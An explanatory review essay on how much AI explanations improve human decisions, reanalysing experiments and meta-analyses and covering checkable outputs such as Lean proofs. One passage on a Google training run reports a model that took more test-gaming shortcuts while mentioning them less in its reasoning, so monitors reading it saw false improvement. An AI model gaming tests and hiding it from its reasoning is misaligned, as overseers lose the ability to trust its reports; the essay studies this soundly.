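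The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. Researchers collect people's decisions without the explanation, then calculate how well an ideal agent could do if it saw only those decisions. The human-complementary value is the gap between this score and *R*(*X*). In the scanner example, it is 100% − 70%, or 30 percentage points. The ideal agent treats the decisions as evidence, so a doctor who was wrong 90% of the time would count as very well informed. Anyone who knew her record could do the opposite of what she said. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) contains an earlier version of this measure and applies it in reverse, to find out how much people know that isn't reflected in an AI system's outputs.

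The 30 points overstate how much an explanation can add, because they are measured from what the doctor knows without the AI. The AI's output alone already takes her from 70% to 90%, so an explanation can add at most 10 points, and the one in the example adds 4.

The behavioural value is the explanation's effect on real decisions. Researchers estimate it by giving the explanation to randomly chosen users and comparing their average score with that of users who have AI-only support. It can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who decided from the odds alone. Guo and colleagues regard this second result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the odds would have helped them too.

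All three values depend on the utilities. In one version of the paper's medical example, a doctor scores −100 for a needless biopsy and −10 for skipping one, whether or not the patient is ill. She would do a biopsy only if she were more than 90% sure of the disease, a threshold few dermatologists would accept. Where people disagree about utilities, Guo and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for every probability threshold at which a doctor might switch from waiting to acting, and reporting the lowest result. But any signal is worthless to a doctor with an extreme enough threshold, such as one who biopsies everyone, so researchers would have to limit the range to thresholds that a sensible doctor might hold.

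### Two experiments reanalysed

In the first experiment, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. The system was right 87% of the time, and workers who saw only its output were right 61.9% of the time.

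Guo and colleagues estimate how much each kind of explanation improved accuracy when added to the output. Heat maps that highlighted the ten most influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, raised it by 8 points. In a third group, heat maps that highlighted ten random words raised it by 7 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the real heat maps (7 to 13 points) and the random ones (3 to 10 points) overlap.

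Random highlighting can't have told anyone which reviews were fake. What it did was make people follow the system more. Workers followed 73.4% of outputs when they saw random heat maps and 78.7% when they saw real ones. Suppose someone follows 78.7% of the outputs of an 87% accurate system, chosen by lot, and gives the opposite answer to the rest. She will be right in

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%

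of cases. The workers with real heat maps were right in 72.5%. Almost all of their improvement is what they would have got from trusting the system more without any ability to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Lai and Tan also tried a single sentence giving the system's accuracy, with no explanation, and it raised workers' accuracy to 74.6%.

An ideal agent who knew the accuracy figure but couldn't spot fake reviews would have followed every output and scored 87%. The workers fell far short of this, and both the heat maps and the sentence brought them closer. For a hotel website, that might be all that matters. But encouraging users to follow the system would lower accuracy wherever they know better than it does, and we can't tell from a behavioural value of 0.10 whether it came from information or persuasion. We can tell here because the experiment included random heat maps, which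 few experiments do.

Guo and colleagues calculate that the workers' own decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal agent could have learned from the reviews. By themselves, the real heat maps and the similar reviews contained between 26% and 39% of what the workers were missing. The workers could have gained the rest only by reading the reviews more skilfully.

In the second experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether reviews of beers and books were positive. People in the baseline condition already saw the system's confidence. Compared with that baseline, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues find that these explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and conclude that their method would have predicted the failure to improve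 accuracy.

That may be so, but they made the prediction after the results were in, and a simpler account fits both experiments: explanations persuade people to follow the system more often. This couldn't have helped much with beer and book reviews, where the system was right 84% of the time, roughly as often as people without help, but it was bound to help with hotel reviews. A better test would use a system no more accurate than its users, with explanations that contain a lot they don't know. If accuracy rose, the likely reason would be the information in the explanations.

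The ceilings are also estimates. No two reviews are the same, so an ideal agent that had seen the right answers could memorise them and score 100%. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues sort similar reviews into clusters and let the agent see only which cluster a review belongs to. They acknowledge that people who read the full text might notice things the agent can't, in which case its score would not be an upper limit. They recommend showing people the simplified version too, but the participants in both of these experiments read the full reviews.

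### A model audit with simulated auditors

Guo and colleagues also applied their method to auditing, where the user is a researcher looking for faults in a model. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test, they picked one of the two at random and had it continue a piece of text. The auditor had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

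The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of text. Auditors saw the original text, the continuation and short descriptions of the one to five most important features. Descriptions of one or two features made no difference to their accuracy, but three raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. An ideal agent could have got almost all the available information from the first three, so the auditors left most of it unused. Guo and colleagues suggest that training might help.

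However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made the auditors' decisions, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. The 0.04 therefore reflects how Qwen3-14B responds to these descriptions, and human auditors might do much better or much worse.

The instructions may also have affected the results. The prompts described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst only when they included features. This can't explain why five features worked better than one, since those prompts were otherwise the same. The question in the prompts was also whether the model was "toxic/harmful", while the score depended on which data the model was trained on, and the prompts didn't mention that half the cases involved the toxic model. Hullman herself argues that an experiment is very hard to interpret unless participants know the possible states, the actions, the scoring rule and the odds. Some of the information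 that the simulated auditors seemed to fail to use may have been useless for the question as the prompts worded it.

### Redundant or swamped?

The redundancy result looks a lot like the swamping problem. An ideal doctor who has the photograph has no further use for the heat map, just as Brown's driver has no further use for her system's reliability once she knows that both directions are right. Both arguments apply to more than explanations, since the swamping problem counts equally against accuracy and the redundancy result against the outputs themselves.

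But unlike the swamping argument, the redundancy result doesn't assume that the output is correct or that the user follows it. The ideal doctor may be quite unsure about the lesion, and the system may be wrong about it. The result holds whether the system is right 60% or 99% of the time, so it gives no special reason to think that accurate systems don't need explanations. It is also a mathematical theorem, whereas the swamping argument depends on a claim that philosophers still dispute, that a means adds nothing once its end is present.

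The swamping argument also relies on the biopsy result to judge a decision, while the value of information depends on what the doctor knows when she has to act. In a discussion below her 2023 blog post, Hullman imagines someone who accepts an AI system's suggestion because she correctly thinks it is more likely than she is to be right, but the suggestion turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would count this as overreliance, though she made the best choice she could. Similarly, the doctor in the scanner example wrongly overruled the system on three marked images. This counts as underreliance, even though she was following the policy that gave her the most correct decisions overall.

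The calculation, like the first two premises of the swamping argument, counts only what helps with a decision that someone has already specified. An explanation can sometimes show that the specification was wrong. A reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The advice is accurate, but the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women. Some students who learned this would major in physics out of indignation. The explanation made their decisions worse if the measure is how much they later regret their choice, but these students would deny that regret was all they cared about. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should be able to count this as a benefit.

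## Telling correct outputs from incorrect ones

A doctor who could tell which of her system's outputs were correct would follow those and use her own judgement for the rest. An explanation can help her do this by exposing an error, but it can also make her doubt an output that was right. Such doubt matters more when the system is more accurate, because more of its outputs are right.

### How much a caught error is worth

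The earlier formula for a user's share of correct decisions covered only choices between two options. For a more general version, keep *a* as the system's accuracy, and let *r* be the chance that the user decides correctly when the output is correct and *c* the chance that she does so when it is incorrect. The accuracy of her decisions is then

*a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*.

With more than two options, rejecting a wrong output isn't enough, because she also has to find the right answer.

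Suppose the dermatologist's system is 95% accurate. She decides correctly on 98% of the lesions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, so her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 94.1%. The clinic then adds explanations, which make her more critical. She now decides correctly on 97% of the lesions the system gets right and 39% of those it gets wrong. Her accuracy is still 94.1%, because for every 10,000 lesions she catches 95 more errors but also rejects 95 more correct outputs.

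When the system is 95% accurate, a one-point fall in *r* therefore cancels a 19-point rise in *c*. For a system with accuracy *a*, the ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*), which rises steeply as accuracy increases.

| System accuracy | Rise in *c* that offsets a one-point fall in *r* | Gain from catching every error, for a user who would otherwise follow every output |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 points | 20 points |
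| 90% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 95% | 19 points | 5 points |
| 99% | 99 points | 1 point |

The dermatologist's 94.1% is also slightly worse than the 95% she would get by following every output. If she rejects two correct outputs in 100, she has to catch 38% of the errors just to match a colleague who never questions the system. (This counts all mistakes as equally bad. A clinic that dreads missed melanomas would accept a worse exchange rate for catching them.)

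Many users reject far more than two correct outputs in 100. If a system is 95% accurate, a user who rejects 10% of its correct outputs loses 9.5 percentage points of accuracy, nearly twice the 5 points she could gain by catching every error. An explanation could therefore help her most by stopping her from rejecting correct outputs. Telling her to follow every output would also do that, so an explanation is better than that instruction only if it also helps her catch errors.

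### Checking an answer and finding one

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make decisions when it makes the AI's output easy to verify. In their main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

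They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match can take a computer a very long time, but anyone can check the finished map, which corresponds to the explanation, by looking at each border once.

Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. If the system draws a route that goes through a wall, the user can tell that the route is wrong, but not whether there is another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't show whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest routes to all three would help, though the user would still have to trust that each route was the shortest to its exit.

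Highlighting part of a text can help users check some answers but not others. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace, the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if a system labels a film review "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the user may be reassured and never reach the last line, where the reviewer calls the film terrible. To check the label, she has to read the whole review, as she would have without the highlighting.

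Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of this second kind rarely expose errors. A system can reach a wrong answer for a reason that looks sensible, like the praise for the special effects. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a user who spots the bad reason may reject a correct output. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem from scratch, so she saves no time.

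Fok and Weld sort 29 experimental results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public, and whether a highlighted phrase "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

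When checking is easy, even an inaccurate system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right about only 10% of images but whose explanations let people see at once whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the correct outputs and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. In both cases, *r* rises to 1 and *c* is no lower than the person's unaided accuracy.

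In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can be useful without letting the user verify the answer, because it doesn't have to reveal the right answer directly. The system's overall accuracy is the same figure for every patient, so it can't verify the output for any one of them. But if the figure is low, a doctor who has felt a hard lump under the skin knows to give more weight to the lump. Similarly, learning that the system had relied on the scanner mark didn't tell the doctor whether the lesion was a melanoma, but it improved her decisions because she knew when to fall back on her own judgement.

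Fok and Weld have a partial reply. They treat verification as a matter of degree, and they allow that an explanation can help by revealing a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer classifier that highlights something outside the lung. But if any evidence about whether an output is correct counts as a little verification, then the claim that only verification helps says little. Guo and colleagues seem right that the strict version of the claim is false. Researchers can still test the remaining prediction, that explanations should help most when checking them takes much less work than doing the task.

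### Mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Online participants had to pick the true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

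In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions and, in an exploratory analysis, also gave more correct answers overall. The researchers had expected a benefit in 25-by-25 mazes too, but didn't find one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking an AI's suggestion against what they stand to gain. In a small maze, finding the exit takes about as long as checking the path the AI shows, so the path saves no time. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, and people who have only the suggestion tend to accept it. Showing them the path lets them check the suggestion with little effort.

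Their later studies varied how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a correct answer paid. Some participants got the route as a list of words ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information as the highlighted path but took more work. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path, and about as many as people who had no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In one small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

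These results are good evidence that people don't routinely follow AI systems blindly, and that they act differently when checking is easy enough. They are weaker evidence about real systems. A program that can turn the path blue at a wall must have data on where the walls are, so it could have found the right exit in the first place. Every wrong suggestion in these experiments also came with a visible flaw, so checking was a sure way to catch errors. But a melanoma classifier may misclassify a lesion while highlighting the same area of skin a good dermatologist would have examined.

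### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, reports two experiments with professionals using a trained AI system. One took place at a Siemens electronics factory, and the other involved 113 radiologists in the United States. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to receive the same AI support with or without an explanation.

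The factory workers had 35 minutes to sort 200 images of electronic products into faultless and defective. Everyone saw a quality score from the AI system and a picture of a faultless product for comparison. One group also saw a heat map showing where a defect might be. The radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. They all saw a score, and one group also saw a heat map.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
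|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Incorrect outputs rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory study, workers with heat maps followed more of the correct outputs and rejected more of the incorrect ones than workers without them. They took no longer, at about five seconds an image. The heat maps probably helped because workers could check them, as people checked the maze path. Each heat map showed a spot that the worker could compare with the picture of the faultless product to see whether a component was missing.

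Even so, most of the benefit came from workers following more of the system's correct outputs. The system detected 92.9% of the defects, and its balanced accuracy of 95.6% implies that it passed about 98.3% of the faultless products, so its ordinary accuracy must lie between those two figures. Even at 92.9%, following correct outputs 5.1 points more often added 0.929 × 5.1 = 4.7 points to the accuracy of the workers' decisions, while rejecting incorrect ones 10.5 points more often added 0.071 × 10.5 = 0.7 points. Workers without heat maps did seven points worse than the system by itself, while those with heat maps did 0.7 points better than it on average, and nearly three quarters of them beat it.

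The sample was also small. Workers from a single shift made 9,600 assessments, which means 48 people if each finished the 200 images. The effect was large enough to be convincing for that factory. How far it extends to other inspection work probably depends on whether workers there have something as useful as the reference picture.

The radiologists' overall performance also improved, but for a different reason. Those with heat maps followed more correct outputs and more incorrect ones. A heat map shows a radiologist where to look on an X-ray, but she still has to decide whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion, as she would without the map.

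By the formula, the gain still outweighed the loss. The reported figures imply that the system was right on about 90% of the X-rays, so following more correct outputs added roughly 8.7 points and rejecting fewer incorrect ones subtracted about 0.7. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from about 32% of the clear X-rays to about 23%.

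Requiring the radiologists to follow every output would have reduced false alarms even further, but they would have missed many more lesions, since the system by itself found only 71.4% of them. The radiologists were much better than the system at finding lesions and much worse at recognising healthy lungs. The heat maps brought them closer to the system's performance on healthy lungs without making them worse at finding lesions. This effect isn't visible in the overall rates of accepting and rejecting outputs.

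### When explanations mainly persuade

In several earlier experiments, people showed the same pattern as the radiologists but without the benefits. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, who studied beer and book reviews, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's output whether it was right or wrong. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this was true even of explanations written by human experts. On the reviews that the system got wrong, people did worse than they would have done without AI. Because the system was only about as accurate as its users, agreeing with it more often did little to improve their decisions.

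In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants could see the model's whole formula, which is a completely faithful explanation, while others saw only its estimates. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting what the model would estimate. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct it.

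The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd features. This is a problem for the idea that faithful explanations are enough. The formula fully described how the model reached its price, and anyone who thought about an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms could have seen that the formula would misprice it. People with a page of figures to read evidently tended to miss this.

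Heat maps did little better at exposing a system with an obvious bias. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and adding heat maps increased the gain to 4.4 points.

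The researchers also built models with deliberate biases. One of these diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so in principle the clinicians could have used them to detect the bias. If they had done so and ignored the model, their accuracy would have returned to about 73%.

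These clinicians faced a worse case than a dermatologist using a well-tested system normally would. But a system that is accurate overall can behave like this for one group of patients, and the experiment suggests that heat maps are a poor way for busy clinicians to detect the problem. A researcher comparing hundreds of these heat maps might notice the pattern quickly.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used "cognitive forcing", such as making users wait to see the AI's explanation, to get people to engage with explanations instead of skimming them. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but it also made people reject more correct outputs, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least. With a more accurate system, the same increase in caution would have done more harm than good.

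### Reasons written by language models

Nearly all of these experiments used highlights, heat maps or formulas as explanations. A language model can instead write fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people who used a language model's responses to answer questions with definite answers. Participants relied more on responses that included explanations, whether those responses were correct or incorrect.

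Links to sources and inconsistencies in the explanation, such as a detail that contradicted an earlier one, both reduced reliance on incorrect responses. Readers can easily spot a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject, but checking for contradictions catches only careless errors. A model that became better at writing would contradict itself less often, and its remaining wrong answers would be harder to notice.

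Sources are a more promising check if people read them properly. In the experiment with the dermatology system CORA, physicians who thought a citation supported an incorrect answer were much less likely to resist it. Like any other explanation, a citation can evidently persuade people of a wrong answer if they misjudge what it supports or if the source is wrong.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user might hope to catch errors by reading it. This works only if the reasoning mentions what went wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that shows how the reasoning can leave this out. The developers wanted to discourage shortcuts, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.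 They accidentally applied the penalty for shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well.

Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that produced no released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

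Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 of them out of its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, it took 126 at the end and left out about 46. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning to catch shortcuts would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

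Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The reasoning was still informative at the end, when the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, but it had become less so because training rewarded it for looking clean. Training a model to write explanations that users find convincing might create a similar pressure, though this run didn't test that.

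A user can check whether a program works by running it on new inputs instead of reading the model's account of how it wrote the program. If the program fails, it is wrong, however sensible the model's reasoning was.

### Answers that anyone can check

Mathematics has the clearest examples of outputs that people can check without any account of the system behind them. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A simple one is

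*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. To calculate it, we take the derivative of each part of the map with respect to each variable. For this map, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1, whatever *x* and *y* are. We can easily undo the map from its result (*u*, *v*), since *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*². The conjecture held that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse like this one.

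Fable's map has three variables, a constant non-zero determinant and no inverse. To check the determinant, a mathematician works out nine derivatives, combines them, and sees that all the variables cancel, leaving a non-zero constant. To check that there is no inverse, she puts two different points into the map and gets the same result. An inverse would have to send that result back to both points, which is impossible.

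A computer does all this almost instantly. Quantum Calculus's *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of code for it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map with a proof-checking program called Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry with the same date as Alpöge's announcement. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. As with the maze, checking the answer takes less work than finding it, but here the gap is much larger.

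Some mathematicians still want an explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI system didn't give one and try to supply it themselves. They show that a few simple properties account for which terms appear in the map, but leave open why those terms have the coefficients they do. That question is legitimate, but mathematicians can accept that the conjecture is false without answering it. The swamping argument comes closest to describing a real user in this case. The mathematician already knows that the output is correct, so an explanation can't improve her decision to accept it.

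### Proofs too long to read

A counterexample can be a single line, but a proof that something is always true may run to thousands of pages. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a fairly small program, called the kernel, checks every step. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof or know how an AI system came up with it.

A user who is given a proof checked in Lean still has to read the statement it proves. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive integers and *n* is an integer of at least 3. The theorem takes two lines to state in Lean, but a careless version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept that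 version as a well-formed statement but reject any attempt to prove it.

A misstated theorem is more dangerous when it happens to be true. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers could meet, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept the proof. Only a person who read the statement would notice that it applied to no numbers.

To know what a Lean proof establishes, a reader has to read the formal statement, which can be quick or very slow. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI system, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers for a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, comes with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries.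 OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

The company Axiom's AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem, in Lean. This proof is among the slowest outputs to check, because a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the statement means. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

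The checker could also be faulty. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. Lean's developers fixed the bugs and now supply four more kernels, so that users can check a proof with several different programs. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

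None of these safeguards requires anyone to understand the AI system. For a reader who has checked the statement and run the proof through several kernels, *r* and *c* are both close to 1. The system's accuracy then affects how often she gets a proof she can use, but has almost no effect on how often she accepts a false theorem.

At the other extreme, Fok and Weld imagine a lender with two identical loan applications. A system predicts that both applicants will repay, but one defaults. No explanation could have shown the lender which prediction was wrong, because the applications did not differ. Fok and Weld, like Hullman, would therefore judge the lender's reliance on the system by what she knew when she decided, not by whether the applicants repaid.

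## The average effect of explanations across experiments

Experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results. Heat maps made factory workers more accurate, while seeing a pricing model's full formula made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between them. The meta-analyses published so far suggest that adding explanations to a system's output improves users' decisions only slightly on average.

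### Putting experiments on one scale

A gain of three percentage points might be large in one task and trivial in another. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary within the groups. Hedges' *g* also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s* × [1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)].

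Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the groups' averages, *s* is the standard deviation and *N* is the total number of participants. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes two experiments by Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues that show how the measure works. In the first, people predicted incomes from census data. The 50 participants who saw explanations averaged 73% accuracy, and the 50 who saw only the AI's output averaged 70%. The standard deviation was about 10.6 points, so the 3-point difference gave a *g* of 0.28. In the second, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the same kind of explanation lowered average accuracy from 63.9% to 60%. Scores varied less in this task, so the 3.9-point drop gave a *g* of −0.55.

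A meta-analysis averages such figures, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Most of the meta-analyses discussed here use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between experiments and estimates the average of these effects. They also report *I*², the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain.

### What explanations add to the output

The most direct evidence comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pools 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made choices that were either correct or incorrect. Haag makes two comparisons.

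| Comparison | Participants | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with explanation, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Output with explanation, against AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

The first comparison flatters explanations because it gives them credit for the output as well. Only the second measures what they add. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the first effect is worth about five percentage points and the second about one. (The two rows draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of what the output contributes.)

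A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Most experiments are far smaller, so a nonsignificant result in one of them is weak evidence that explanations have no benefit.

Schemmer and colleagues had found nearly the same average four years earlier with much less data. Six of the nine articles in their meta-analysis compared explanations with AI-only support. These six supplied 11 comparisons, with an average effect of 0.07 (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so a designer adding explanations to a new system couldn't have known from this evidence whether they would help or do harm.

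The two analyses treat confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues count them as explanations, while some of Haag's AI-only groups saw them alongside the AI's output. Haag's choice seems better for measuring what explanations add, because a confidence score indicates how likely an output is to be correct, but not why the system produced it. It also means that some of the explanations in Haag's analysis were compared with a stronger baseline than the output alone.

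### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag graded each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. It covers, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups properly and whether they reported results selectively. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

In the comparison with AI-only support, the average effect was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. The confidence interval for the low-risk studies ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so these studies are compatible with no benefit. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer statistically significant.

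The average hardly moved and the interval still lies mostly above zero, so this doesn't mean that the effect disappeared. The average for the high-risk studies is also uncertain because there are so few of them. But the pattern suggests that 0.09 is a little too high. Haag found no such pattern in the comparison with no support, where the low-risk studies reported somewhat larger effects than those with some concerns.

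The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so their effect could be anywhere from moderately harmful to about twice the average effect estimated for feature attribution.

These categories are also crude. Feature attribution includes both a heat map that directs a factory worker to a spot she can compare with a faultless product and highlighted praise in a film review that ends by calling the film terrible. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and its task matters more than the explanation's type, but the analysis didn't measure fit. Sorting the studies by how easily users could check the output, as Fok and Weld did with a smaller set, might be more informative.

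Five of the 68 comparisons with AI-only support were unusually far from the average. Without them, the average rose slightly, to 0.10, and *I*² fell from 50% to 15%. Haag takes this to mean that a few unusual conditions account for most of the variation. That may be right, but removing the most extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike. The five could include the tasks in which explanations help or harm people most, which a designer would want to know about.

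### People and AI together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, which is called complementary performance. They found 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 that described 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the analysis includes 370 effect sizes.

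On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination on average beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Ángel Cabrera and others, which used AI systems that were 73% accurate. Working alone, people were right about 55% of hotel reviews. With the AI they were right about 69%, so they would have done better by always following it. With pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

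A highly accurate system will usually outperform its users, so −0.54 is the more relevant figure. People in the experiments behind that figure lost accuracy by rejecting the AI's output when it was correct.

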